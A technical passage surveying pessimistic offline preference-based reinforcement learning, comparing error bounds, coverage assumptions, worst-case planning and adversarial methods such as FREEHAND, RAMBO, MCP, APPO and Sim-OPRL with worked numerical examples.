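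This argument uses only the fact that an episode's total reward lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore the same for $R^\circ$ as for the true reward. The interaction still exists, but it adds nothing to the bound, which already covers the case where every wrong transition loses the whole reward of an episode.

In the earlier example with a safe and a risky action, the dynamics term was −0.20 and the interaction term was +0.40, for a sum of +0.20. Under this argument, the upper bound on the error is 0.8, which is the total absolute difference in probabilities times the largest reward, 1.

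If the reward per step can be as high as 1, then $R_{\max}=H$ and the dynamics term grows as $H^2$, like the corresponding term in the simulation lemma.

### The price of a wide reward range

The factor $\kappa$ converts an error in preference probabilities into an error in rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model it is

$$\kappa=e^{R_{\max}}+2+e^{-R_{\max}},$$

one over the smallest slope of the preference curve. The curve is almost flat at its ends. A reward gap of 5 means that people pick the worse trajectory about 7 times in 1,000, and a gap of 6 means 2 or 3 times in 1,000. Telling the two gaps apart takes thousands of comparisons.

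| Largest total reward | Chance that the best trajectory beats the worst | $\kappa$ | $HR_{\max}$ for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 95% | 22 | 60 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 100 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 | 200 |

The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of $\kappa$. Increasing the range from 1 to 5 therefore multiplies this number by about 875, or by 35 if the required accuracy is a fixed fraction of the range.

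The last two columns also show which model limits the guarantee when coverage and class sizes are equal. For a range of 1, the dynamics term is larger once an episode has more than 5 steps, but for a range of 5, the reward term stays larger up to 30 steps. The simulation lemma suggests that dynamics errors dominate over long horizons, but it takes the reward error as given and doesn't account for how many preferences are needed to make that error small.

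Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, attribute this exponential dependence to the Bradley-Terry model rather than to the proofs. It is most serious when total rewards grow with the length of the episode, because $\kappa$ then grows exponentially with the horizon. However, the bound is a worst case. If most recorded pairs have nearly equal total rewards, the labels lie on the steep part of the curve and are more informative than $\kappa$ implies.

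Zhan and colleagues also study labels that compare two actions in the same state. With these labels, the constant depends on how much value one poor action can lose, which may be far less than the range of total rewards. But the labeller has to judge each action by what would follow under optimal behaviour, which is hard for a person to know. The algorithm for these labels takes the action with the highest estimate rather than planning for the worst case. Its guarantee instead requires that another action is rarely almost as good as the best one.

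### Covering whole trajectories

If the class of reward functions is unrestricted, $C_R$ can be as large as the square root of the trajectory ratio, which is the largest ratio between how often the comparison policy produces a trajectory and how often the data contain it. The number of pairs needed grows with $C_R^2$, so it can grow in proportion to the trajectory ratio.

Trajectory ratios can be much larger than per-step ratios. Suppose the recorded policy picks one of two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and the comparison policy always picks the first. The ratio is 2 at each step but $2^{20}$, about a million, for the whole trajectory. A per-step ratio of $C$ can grow to $C^H$ over $H$ steps. The trajectory ratio can even be infinite if the data contain every step of a trajectory but never all of them together.

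Zhan and colleagues prove that good per-step coverage is not enough in general, even when the reward is a sum over steps. In their example there is one state, and only the last two actions matter. Either action $a$ earns 1 each time and $b$ earns nothing, or the other way round. The data contain only the first two rows of this table, here in equal numbers:

| Last two actions | Total if $a$ earns 1 | Total if $b$ earns 1 | Share of the data |
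|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, then $b$ | 1 | 1 | Half |
| $b$, then $a$ | 1 | 1 | Half |
| $a$, then $a$ | 2 | 0 | None |
| $b$, then $b$ | 0 | 2 | None |

Each action makes up half the data at each step, so the per-step ratio for either optimal policy is only 2. But all recorded trajectories have the same total reward, so people's preferences between them are coin flips whichever action earns the reward. However many labels the learner has, any policy earns at least 1 less than the optimal total of 2 in one of the two cases. $C_R$ is infinite because the wrong reward function makes no error on the recorded pairs. FREEHAND would still choose a sensible policy that earns 1 in both cases, such as $a$ followed by $b$, because repeating $a$ could earn 1 less than the recorded behaviour.

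Another lower bound applies when rewards depend on the whole trajectory. With enough data and a trajectory ratio of at most $C$, the unavoidable loss is of order $\sqrt{(C-1)/N}$, so FREEHAND's dependence on the ratio and on $N$ is close to the best possible in this setting.

Later work found a large class of problems that avoid this difficulty. Jia and colleagues assume that rewards add up over steps and that the data was collected by a single Markov policy, one that looks only at the current state. The counterexample violates the second condition because its last action depends on the one before. A Markov policy that chose each action half the time would also record $a,a$ and $b,b$, and preferences for or against those sequences would soon be enough to identify which action earns the reward.

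Under these conditions, let $f(\tau)$ be a reward model's error on the total reward of a trajectory. Jia and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[f(\tau)^2\big]\;\le\;c\,H^3\,C_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[f(\tau)^2\big],$$

where $C_\pi$ is the per-step ratio. The idea is that errors before and after a given state cannot reliably cancel. With a Markov policy, what happened before the state is independent of what happens after it. If the errors on either side varied much, the total error would vary too, and the recorded totals would expose it.

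The constant in their proof is 7,425, so the result is weaker than the trajectory ratio for short episodes. With a per-step ratio of 2 and two random actions as above, it becomes stronger at 29 steps. At 100 steps it gives a factor of about $1.5\times10^{10}$, compared with a trajectory ratio of about $10^{30}$. Jia and colleagues prove a similar bound for preferences. It doesn't improve on the trajectory ratio for a language model whose state is the whole text so far, because the last state then contains the entire trajectory and the two ratios are equal.

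Ren and Xie obtain a pessimistic guarantee that needs only per-step coverage of the best policy, including when the labels are preferences. Their algorithm has no explicit world model. In each round it jointly picks a reward function and a value function that rate the current policy low relative to the recorded actions while still fitting the labels and the recorded transitions. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated values. As in FREEHAND, a single minimisation makes the learner cautious about both the reward and future value.

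### What the guarantee assumes

FREEHAND's guarantee rests on several conditions:

- The true reward function is among the candidate rewards and the true dynamics are among the candidate dynamics. Otherwise the lowest margin may lie above the true one.
- People choose according to the assumed preference model, without a consistent bias.
- Every candidate reward is bounded, including on trajectories that cannot occur in reality.
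- The data cover the comparison policy for both models, so $C_R$ and $C_T$ are finite.
- The planner finds the exact solution in step 4.

The last condition is the main practical obstacle. The planner has to search over policies that may depend on the entire history and, for each one, find the worst reward function and the worst dynamics. Zhan and colleagues call this step computationally hard in general. For practical use, they suggest replacing the hard limits of the confidence set with a term in the objective that favors a good fit to the labels.

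### Summed penalties and the joint worst case

The summed penalties that Pace and colleagues analyse can use the same two confidence sets, so a direct comparison is possible. In the example with the safe and the risky action, the risky action leads to state X with probability $p$ and otherwise to state Y, which is worth 0.5. Suppose the sets allow any reward $x$ between 0 and 1 for X, and any $p$ between 0.1 and 0.5. The value of the risky action is

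$$p\,x+0.5\,(1-p).$$

The lowest value is 0.25, at $x=0$ and $p=0.5$. The summed penalties gave −0.55. The true value is 0.45.

| Method | Value of the risky action | Choice if the safe action is worth 0.6 | Choice if the safe action is worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caution | 0.75 | Risky (wrong) | Risky (right) |
| Summed penalties | −0.55 | Safe (right) | Safe (wrong) |
| Joint worst case | 0.25 | Safe (right) | Risky (right) |

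The agent chooses correctly both times only when it plans for the joint worst case. With the summed penalties, it chooses an action worth 0.2 over one worth 0.45.

The penalties make the estimate too low because they count the same danger twice. The starting estimate of 0.75 already includes a 0.5 probability of reaching X. Subtracting 0.5 for the uncertain reward gives 0.25, which is the joint worst case. The dynamics penalty then subtracts another 0.8, even though any other permitted probability of reaching X would make the risky action better when the reward for X is 0.

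The dynamics penalty is also too large on its own. It counts the shifted probability of 0.4 twice, once for leaving Y and once for arriving at X, and multiplies both by the largest possible reward. The shift actually lowers the risky action's value by only 0.2. But even a penalty of 0.2 would leave the risky action at 0.05, below the safe action's 0.2.

When summed penalties use the full width of the same sets, the penalised value is never higher than the joint worst case. The proof that the penalised value underestimates the true value applies to every pair of models in the sets, since any pair could be the true one. The penalised value is therefore at most the value under the worst pair. If the sets contain the true models, neither estimate exceeds the true value, and the joint worst case is at least as tight.

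Penalties are much easier to compute than the joint worst case. The learner computes a penalty for each state and action separately, then runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The joint worst case depends on the whole policy, because the dynamics that are worst for one policy may be harmless for another.

### Two sets or one set of complete hypotheses

Even the joint worst case can be too cautious, because separate uncertainty sets for the reward and the dynamics allow the worst of each to occur together, which may be very unlikely. For this reason, the agent would choose the safe action over the risky one if the safe action were worth 0.3.

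Independent errors partly cancel on average. If the reward error has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the dynamics error one of 0.4, their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2}=0.5$, compared with 0.7 if the two standard deviations simply added. This reduction is at most 29%, reached when the standard deviations are equal, so it doesn't change how fast a bound shrinks with more data. It also disappears if the errors have a common cause, such as a faulty sensor that distorts both the recorded states and what the labellers see.

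A learner can account for uncertainty in both models by keeping one set of hypotheses, each specifying both the dynamics and the reward. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent of this kind. Each hypothesis predicts the next observation and reward from the whole history. The agent gives each hypothesis a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then selects hypotheses, highest weight first, until their combined weight exceeds a share $\beta$ of the total, and follows the policy with the best worst case across the selected hypotheses.

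Suppose, in the example, that the reward for X is 1 with weight 0.9 and 0 with weight 0.1. Independently, the probability of reaching X is 0.1 with weight 0.9 and 0.5 with weight 0.1.

| Reward of X | Probability of X | Weight | Value of the risky action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

With $\beta=0.95$, the agent keeps the first three hypotheses, and the worst case is 0.45. It would correctly prefer the risky action to a safe one worth 0.3. Separate 95% sets for the reward and the probability would keep both values of each, so all four combinations would remain and the worst case would be 0.25. If a common cause made the two unlikely values occur together, the first row would have a weight of 0.9 and the last row a weight of 0.1. The agent would then keep the last row and choose the safe action.

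Unlike FREEHAND, Cohen and Hutter's agent observes numerical rewards, learns while acting, and can hand over any decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor, according to their weights. It defers if the mentor's value under that pair exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. In the long run, the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the chance that it defers falls to zero.

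The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event $E$ that is simple enough to compute, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w},$$

where $w$ is the prior weight of the true hypothesis and $c_E$ is a positive constant that depends on the event. The proof considers a hypothesis that matches the truth until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. As long as $E$ has not happened, no data can count against this hypothesis relative to the truth, so its weight stays at $c_E$ times the weight of the truth. If $\beta$ is high enough, the hypothesis remains in the set and gives any plan that immediately causes $E$ a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another plan or, if every plan has a worst case of zero, defers to the mentor.

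This rival hypothesis predicts the same observations as the truth and differs only in its rewards after $E$. The agent therefore avoids unprecedented events because it is uncertain about their reward, even if it predicts everything else about them correctly. Nobody has to describe the event in advance or recognise it as bad. For the same reason, the agent also avoids unprecedented events that would be good.

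The required level of pessimism can be extreme. With $w=0.1$ and $c_E=0.01$, a $\beta$ of 0.9999 gives a probability of at least 90%, while 0.999 gives no guarantee. A long initial period in which the mentor makes every decision would help, because it raises the weight of the true hypothesis before the agent acts on its own.

Cohen and Hutter contrast their approach with older robust planners, which assume that every transition probability is known to within some tolerance. An agent could gain this knowledge only by observing the failures it is supposed to avoid. Their agent does not need it, but its hypotheses must include every model that a computer could run within chosen limits on time and memory. They acknowledge that computing the agent's policy is feasible only when the class of models is very simple.

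## Conservative objectives without explicit confidence sets

FREEHAND scores a policy by its lowest margin over two confidence sets, and nobody has a practical way to compute that margin when both models are neural networks. A network belongs to a set only if it fits the entire dataset well enough. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, call the search for the worst pair of models intractable. They make the same objection to the penalties that Pace and colleagues analyse, because in theory each penalty is the largest gap within one of these sets.

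Practical methods drop the confidence sets and build caution into the training objective. Many alternate between changing the policy to raise its estimated value and changing a model to lower that value. Researchers call the part that lowers the value the *adversary*. An extra term in the objective keeps the adversary's model close to the data. Both steps can use gradient descent, so the models can be ordinary neural networks.

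### Caution about one uncertain model

Early methods of this kind used data with recorded rewards, so the main doubt was about the dynamics. *COMBO* (2021) puts the caution into the agent's value estimates. A learned function $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$, and training minimises

$$\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{imagined}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-\text{target})^2\big].$$

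The first part pushes estimates down on imagined state-action pairs and up on recorded ones. The second part is the usual training error, where the target is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Training alternates between updating $Q$ in this way and shifting the policy towards actions with a high $Q$. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says COMBO's main advantage over MOPO and MOReL is that it doesn't need an uncertainty estimate, which can be inaccurate. Engineers still have to choose $\beta$, and *COMBO* lists the lack of an offline way to choose such settings as an open problem.

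This penalty depends on whether a pair is in the data, not on whether anyone has labelled it. An agent with many logged trajectories and few preferences would therefore raise its value estimates on all recorded states, including those where the reward model is unreliable.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, put the caution into the world model instead. Their method, RAMBO, first fits the model to the data and then keeps training it on the loss

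$$\lambda\,V(\pi)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}\big[\log \hat T(s',r\mid s,a)\big],$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the current policy's value inside the model. The second term rewards a good fit to the recorded transitions. The first makes an outcome less probable if it is better than the model's average for that state and action, and more probable if it is worse. With a small $\lambda$ (0.0003 in the experiments), the fit dominates where there are data. Elsewhere nothing opposes the first term, so the model becomes pessimistic there.

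RAMBO averaged 68.9 over twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 64.1 for COMBO and 57.9 for RAMBO without the adversary. Rigter and colleagues chose the best of three settings for each dataset by testing in the real environment. When they chose with an offline rule instead, the average fell to 65.5, barely above COMBO's. On six maze datasets, RAMBO averaged 11, while a method with no world model averaged 63. On some datasets, RAMBO did best with the adversary switched off.

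Formally, RAMBO's adversary also controls the reward, because the networks predict the reward and the next state together. But the loss needs a recorded reward for every transition, so it can't be used with preference labels as it stands.

In *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, Guo, Shao and Geng (2022) argue that both penalties and worst-case models can be too cautious. A penalty discourages an action whose outcome is uncertain even if every possible outcome is equally good. A worst-case planner uses a single model regardless of how plausible it is. Their method keeps a probability distribution over transition models. At each step, it draws $N$ models from this distribution and continues with the one that gives the $k$-th lowest value.

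In the earlier example, suppose the reward model correctly assigns state X a value of 0, and the risky action reaches X with probability 0.1 (weight 0.9) or 0.5 (weight 0.1). The action is then worth 0.45 or 0.25, respectively. With $k=1$, its estimated value is 0.43 for one draw, 0.41 for two and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches the worst case of 0.25 as $N$ grows. Guo and colleagues treat the reward as known to simplify the presentation, but consider the extension to unknown rewards easy.

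### One adversary for both models

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, let an adversary choose the reward and the dynamics together. Their method, Model-based Conservative Planning (MCP), first fits a reward model $\hat R$ and a world model $\hat T$ to $N$ labelled pairs of trajectories. It then looks for the policy that solves

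$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{R',\,T'}\Big\{J_{T',R'}(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[R'(\tau)\big]+\lambda_1E_1(R')+\lambda_2E_2(T')\Big\}.$$

The first two terms are FREEHAND's margin over the recorded behaviour. The other two are regularisers that replace the confidence sets. $E_1$ measures how far the adversary's reward departs from the fitted one on the recorded pairs $(\tau_0,\tau_1)$:

$$E_1(R')=\frac1N\sum_{\text{pairs}}\Big|\big[R'(\tau_1)-R'(\tau_0)\big]-\big[\hat R(\tau_1)-\hat R(\tau_0)\big]\Big|.$$

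Like the preferences, it depends only on differences between trajectories. $E_2$ sums the differences between the probabilities that $T'$ and $\hat T$ assign to the recorded next states, and also averages over the pairs.

The algorithm starts from a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. In each round, the adversary finds the reward and dynamics that minimise the expression for the current policy. The algorithm then updates the policy by *mirror descent*, which multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\eta q}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here $q$ is the action's value under the adversary's models, and $\eta$ is a small step size. For example, if there are two actions whose values differ by 1, an update with $\eta=0.1$ raises the better action's probability from 50% to 52.5%. In the version with a guarantee, the final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from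 all rounds.

A regulariser behaves differently from a hard limit. In the earlier example, the learned models give X a score of 1 and a probability of 0.5, so they value the risky action at 0.75, while the safe one is worth 0.6. Suppose that 2% of the recorded pairs contain one trajectory that reaches X, and that $\lambda_2$ is large enough to stop the adversary from changing the dynamics. If the policy takes the risky action with probability $q$, cutting X's score to 0 lowers the policy's value by $0.5q$ but adds $0.02\lambda_1$ through the regulariser. Ignoring the reference term, which has little effect here, the adversary therefore cuts the score only if $q$ exceeds $0.04\lambda_1$.

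The risky action looks better than the safe one below this threshold, but is worth only 0.25 above it. Training settles near the threshold, so the agent takes the risky action about 4% of the time for $\lambda_1=1$, 40% for $\lambda_1=10$, and always for $\lambda_1$ of 25 or more. With a hard confidence set that contains a score of 0 for X, the agent would always choose the safe action.

### A bound with three parts

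Wang and Zhou prove that, with high probability and up to a constant factor, the loss relative to a comparison policy $\pi_c$ is at most

$$R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\log A}{K}}\;+\;\kappa R_{\max}C_R\sqrt{\frac{\log(M_R/\delta)}{N}}\;+\;HR_{\max}(C_T+W)\sqrt{\frac{\log(M_T/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and $K$ the number of rounds. The first part is the error from stopping the optimisation early, and more computation reduces it. The other two cover the reward and the dynamics, with coverage coefficients much like FREEHAND's. There is again no product of the two errors, because the dynamics part covers the interaction term, as in FREEHAND's proof.

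The new quantity is $W$, which depends on the policies that training passes through. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy in round $k$, $T_k$ the adversary's dynamics in that round, and $D$ the distance between its next-state probabilities and the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

$$W=\max_{k,\,h}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\big[D(T_k,T)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}\big[D(T_k,T)\big]},$$

with both averages taken at step $h$. FREEHAND needs no such term because its confidence set forces every candidate to fit the data. MCP's proof has to show that $T_k$ fits well without being forced to. The argument is that the adversary accepts a worse fit only when this lowers the current policy's value by more than the regulariser adds. How far it can lower that value depends on how wrong the models are where the current policy goes, so the coverage of every intermediate policy enters the bound.

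This weakens the guarantee considerably. Pessimism is supposed to remove the dependence on policies other than $\pi_c$, and $W$ brings part of it back. The regulariser applies no penalty outside the data, so the adversary's dynamics may be badly wrong there. Suppose their error is 0.5 in the states that some intermediate policy visits and about $1/\sqrt N$ on the recorded data. Then $W$ is about $0.5\sqrt N$, which cancels the $1/\sqrt N$ in the bound, so more data no longer helps. Coverage of the comparison policy, which Wang and Zhou describe as the only coverage their result needs, is enough only if $W$ stays small. Their guarantee of doing about as well as the recorded behaviour also contains $W$.

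The theory also sets $\lambda_1$ in proportion to $C_R$ and $\lambda_2$ in proportion to $R_{\max}\sqrt{C_TW}$. None of these coefficients is known in offline learning, so engineers have to tune both regularisers, as they do the two uncertainty penalties.

### Results on simulated robot arms

Wang and Zhou tested MCP on eight tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm, using 500 or 1,000 preference labels. A script generated the labels by comparing the true rewards of 25-step segments. They compared MCP mainly with Kang and Oh's APPO and with a baseline that has no world model, which fits a reward model and trains on its predictions with a standard offline algorithm. The table gives success rates in percent for 1,000 labels. The last column shows results for the same standard algorithm trained on the true rewards.

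| Task | Plain reward model | APPO | MCP | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | 8.5 | 59.0 | 62.9 | 88.3 |
| Press button behind wall | 0.5 | 63.0 | 69.7 | 56.3 |
| Close box | 27.0 | 34.2 | 10.5 | 93.4 |
| Sweep | 87.5 | 17.4 | 20.8 | 98.3 |
| Sweep into hole | 26.0 | 18.2 | 34.1 | 78.8 |
| Turn dial | 69.4 | 81.4 | 48.4 | 75.4 |
| Open drawer | 98.4 | 98.6 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Pull lever | 89.0 | 77.0 | 83.3 | 98.5 |

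Across both label counts, MCP had the best average rank among six methods, at 2.25, followed by APPO at 2.81 and the plain baseline at 2.88. By average success, however, APPO came ahead of MCP, with 55.0% against 51.2%, and the baseline reached 50.0%. MCP beat APPO in 11 of the 16 comparisons, usually by a few points, but lost by more than 30 points on the dial task at both label counts. On the sweeping task, both cautious methods did far worse than the baseline. MCP's scores are averages of three runs, and the other scores come from earlier papers.

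MCP did better on two simulated bodies with many more joints. Its average return was 1,731 on a humanoid, compared with 1,586 for the baseline and 1,365 for APPO. On a four-legged robot, its average return was 2,214, compared with 1,941 for the baseline and 1,638 for APPO. Training MCP took about 34 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 37 minutes for APPO and 23 for the baseline.

The method in these experiments differs from the one in the theorem. It returns the last policy instead of a mixture, adds a term that keeps actions close to the recorded ones, and uses imagined rollouts of only about two steps. Dynamics errors accumulate little over such short rollouts, so the results are better evidence about uncertain rewards than about long-range planning in a faulty simulator.

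Performance also depends on tuning. The success rate on the sweep-into-hole task ranged from 19.9% to 34.1% as $\lambda_1$ varied, although Wang and Zhou report low sensitivity to the regularisers. The headline scores for that task and the drawer task match those of the best settings in these tests, which an offline learner could not run.

In an ablation on the lever task with 1,000 labels and three runs per variant, the policy made little progress when $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$ was 0. Setting $\lambda_1$ to 0 lets the adversary choose any reward function, which makes the estimate more pessimistic and leaves the policy with nothing useful to learn from. The ablation therefore confirms that an adversary must be constrained, but it doesn't support Wang and Zhou's conclusion that the regularisers prevent over-optimism. Testing whether pessimism about both models is necessary would require fixing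 one model at its best fit and letting the adversary change only the other. RAMBO's ablation was closer to this test because it switched the adversary off.

### APPO's different assumptions

Kang and Oh also start from FREEHAND's margin and hold the adversary's reward near the fitted one with a regulariser like $E_1$. Their adversary has no separate control over the dynamics, which stay at the best fit $\hat T$. It chooses a value function $f$, and with it the reward that would make $f$ correct for the current policy:

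$$R_f(s,a)=f(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T,\;a'\sim\pi}\big[f(s',a')\big].$$

This removes the need for imagined rollouts. A standard identity says that a policy's margin over the recorded behaviour equals the sum over steps of

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\,\text{recorded}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[f(s,a')\big]-f(s,a)\Big],$$

so the algorithm can estimate the margin by comparing the policy's actions with the recorded ones in recorded states.

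APPO's guarantee requires a class of value functions that contains the correct one for every policy and every candidate reward, whereas MCP's requires only that the true reward and the true dynamics be among its candidates. APPO also measures coverage by the trajectory ratio, which is never smaller than MCP's reward coefficient when both use the recorded behaviour as the reference. But APPO's bound has no quantity comparable to $W$.

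The two methods also differ in how much data they need to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. APPO needs labelled pairs in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$ and unlabelled trajectories in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the error takes 4 times as many labels and 16 times as many unlabelled trajectories. The second exponent is 4 because APPO evaluates policies on recorded data, and its estimates have to hold for every policy that many rounds of training could produce. MCP evaluates policies inside the world model, and its total data requirement grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$, provided that $W$ doesn't grow with the data. APPO's requirement may be acceptable in practice, since unlabelled trajectories are usually much cheaper than labels.

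In their experiments, Kang and Oh dropped the world model and used the next recorded state instead of a predicted one. APPO's scores therefore come from a method that has no simulator to exploit. This may be reasonable when the recorded data suffice, but it gives up the main benefit of a world model, which is being able to practise behaviour that nobody recorded.

### When the worst case has a formula

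Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) proved in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* that, for certain uncertainty sets, planning for the worst reward in the set is the same as planning with the estimated reward and a penalty on the policy, so no adversary is necessary. Suppose the vector of rewards for a state's actions may differ from its estimate by an error $e$ of length at most $\alpha_R$. The policy's expected reward in that state then changes by $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,e(a)$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the lowest possible value of this sum is $-\alpha_R\lVert\pi_s\rVert$, where $\lVert\pi_s\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities.

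This length is 1 if the policy always takes the same action and 0.5 if it chooses uniformly among four actions, so the penalty is smaller for policies that spread their choices. Suppose two actions have estimated rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and $\alpha_R$ is 0.2. Always taking the better one guarantees an expected reward of 0.40, while choosing each half the time guarantees about 0.41, because an error of length 0.2 cannot lower both rewards by the full 0.2.

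Other common penalties on policies correspond to other sets of rewards. The KL divergence from a reference policy is one example, although its reward set changes with the policy. Derman and colleagues stress that a penalty on the policy alone protects against errors in the reward but not in the dynamics. This matters less for language models, whose dynamics are known.

Uncertain dynamics add a penalty that also depends on the value function. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, give the worst-case value when the transition probabilities in each state may also differ from the estimate by a distance of up to $\alpha_T$:

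$$v(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[\hat R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]-\lVert\pi_s\rVert\big(\alpha_R+\gamma\,\alpha_T\lVert v\rVert\big).$$

Here $\lVert v\rVert$ is the length of the vector of all states' values. A wrong transition can reduce the return by more when more reward is at stake later. This is an equality for a given set, so it shows exactly how the two kinds of caution combine.

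With one state, one action, an estimated reward of 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the estimated value is 10. Reward uncertainty of $\alpha_R=0.1$ alone lowers the value by 1.00, and dynamics uncertainty of $\alpha_T=0.05$ alone lowers it by 3.10. Together they lower it by 3.79, less than the sum of 4.10, because a wrong transition loses less value when future rewards are already lower. Adding the separate losses would count part of the loss twice, like the summed penalties in the earlier comparison.

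The formula is also fast. On a grid of 25 squares, Derman and colleagues needed 0.03 seconds to find the best policy with it and 119 seconds with a standard robust planner, which solves an optimisation problem at every update. However, the method's convergence proof allows only a little uncertainty about the dynamics. It requires $\alpha_T$ to be less than $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt S)$ for $S$ states, which is about 0.001 for $\gamma=0.99$ and 100 states. The uncertainty set also includes errors that stop the probabilities from adding up to 1, as in the one-state example, where 5% of the probability vanishes at each step. Excluding these errors makes the policy less cautious but takes more computation.

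The formula assumes independence in two ways: the worst reward and the worst dynamics can occur together, as with FREEHAND's two sets, and errors in one state place no limits on errors in another. Without independence between states, finding the worst case can be NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The assumption rules out knowledge such as "either X is rare or its reward is accurate", which might hold if frequent visits to X had also produced many labels.

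Using a separate set for each state also fits preference data badly, because each label compares whole trajectories and so ties the rewards of different states together. Suppose the labels show that two steps of a task together earn 1 point more than the recorded behaviour, but not how the point divides between them. Either step could be worth 0, so separate sets allow both to be worth 0 at once, which contradicts the labels. $E_1$ avoids this because it compares the total rewards of trajectories, but MCP then needs an adversary to find the worst case.

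## Asking for preferences on simulated behaviour

Penalties, worst-case planners and adversaries all work with fixed data. But a learner that cannot act in the real environment may still be able to ask people questions. For example, doctors can say which of two simulated treatments they prefer. Their answers reduce uncertainty about the reward but not about the dynamics.

The three-term formula for the value error shows why the questions should concern simulated behaviour. Its reward term and interaction term add up to

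$$\sum d'\,(r'-r),$$

the reward model's error on the visits that the *world model* predicts. If the learned reward is right in the states the simulator produces, both terms disappear and only the dynamics term remains.

In the earlier example, the reward model overrates state X, which the risky action reaches with probability 0.1 in reality but 0.5 in the simulator. Five recorded attempts at the risky action have a 41% chance of including X, while five simulated attempts have a 97% chance. Once people's answers correct the score of X, the estimated value of the risky action falls from 0.75 to 0.25 and the agent chooses the safe action. The estimate is still wrong by 0.20 because the answers did not improve the simulator.

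### How Sim-OPRL chooses a question

The two-penalty objective that Pace and colleagues use is the last stage of a method called Sim-OPRL, which first collects preferences:

1. Fit a world model to the recorded transitions and make it cautious, in practice by penalising disagreement within an ensemble.
2. For each reward function that fits the answers so far, find the policy that would be best in the cautious world model. These policies are the candidates.
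3. Pick the two candidates whose comparison is most uncertain, and run both in the world model.
4. Ask a person which of the two trajectories is better, refit the reward models and return to step 2.

The uncertainty of a comparison is the largest difference between the preference probabilities that two plausible reward functions give:

$$u(\tau_1,\tau_2)=\max_{R_1,R_2}\big|P_{R_1}(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)-P_{R_2}(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)\big|.$$

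If one reward function predicts that people will prefer $\tau_1$ with probability 0.9 and another predicts 0.2, the uncertainty is the difference, 0.7. Step 2 restricts the questions to policies that might turn out to be best, because two terrible policies can be hard to compare, but the answer wouldn't change what the agent does.

The practical version trains five reward models and one candidate policy for each. It generates ten rollouts per candidate, looks for the pair of trajectories with the highest uncertainty, and collects answers in batches to avoid refitting the reward models after every question.

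Sim-OPRL is optimistic about the reward while it collects answers, because a policy becomes a candidate if at least one plausible reward function ranks it first. If that reward function is wrong, the mistake uses up one question, and the answer helps correct it. An offline learner normally has no such chance to correct its mistakes. After the last question, Sim-OPRL can make no more corrections, so it trains the final policy with a penalty for reward uncertainty.

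Preferences can't correct the world model in the same way, because a person's preference for one trajectory over another gives no information about whether either could happen. The method therefore stays pessimistic about the world model throughout. Where the dynamics are poorly known, a policy's estimated value would be unreliable even with the true reward, so asking about that policy would waste a question.

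*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) had already shown how optimistic questions can expose an overrated behaviour. In its navigation task, the first reward model was trained on a few demonstrations and wrongly extrapolated that the agent should continue past the goal into a corner. The ReQueST algorithm generates some of its questions by maximising the predicted reward, so it soon generated questions about that corner. The labels corrected the reward model before the agent acted on it.

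### Two theorems and a floor

An alternative is to ask about pairs of recorded trajectories, as OPRL does (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2022). Pace and colleagues prove a bound for each approach. With recorded pairs, the bound has the same form as FREEHAND's, except that the transition term shrinks with the number of recorded transitions, $N_T$, and the reward term with the number of answers, $N_R$. With imagined pairs, the transition term is the same, but the reward term does not include the coverage factor $C_R$.

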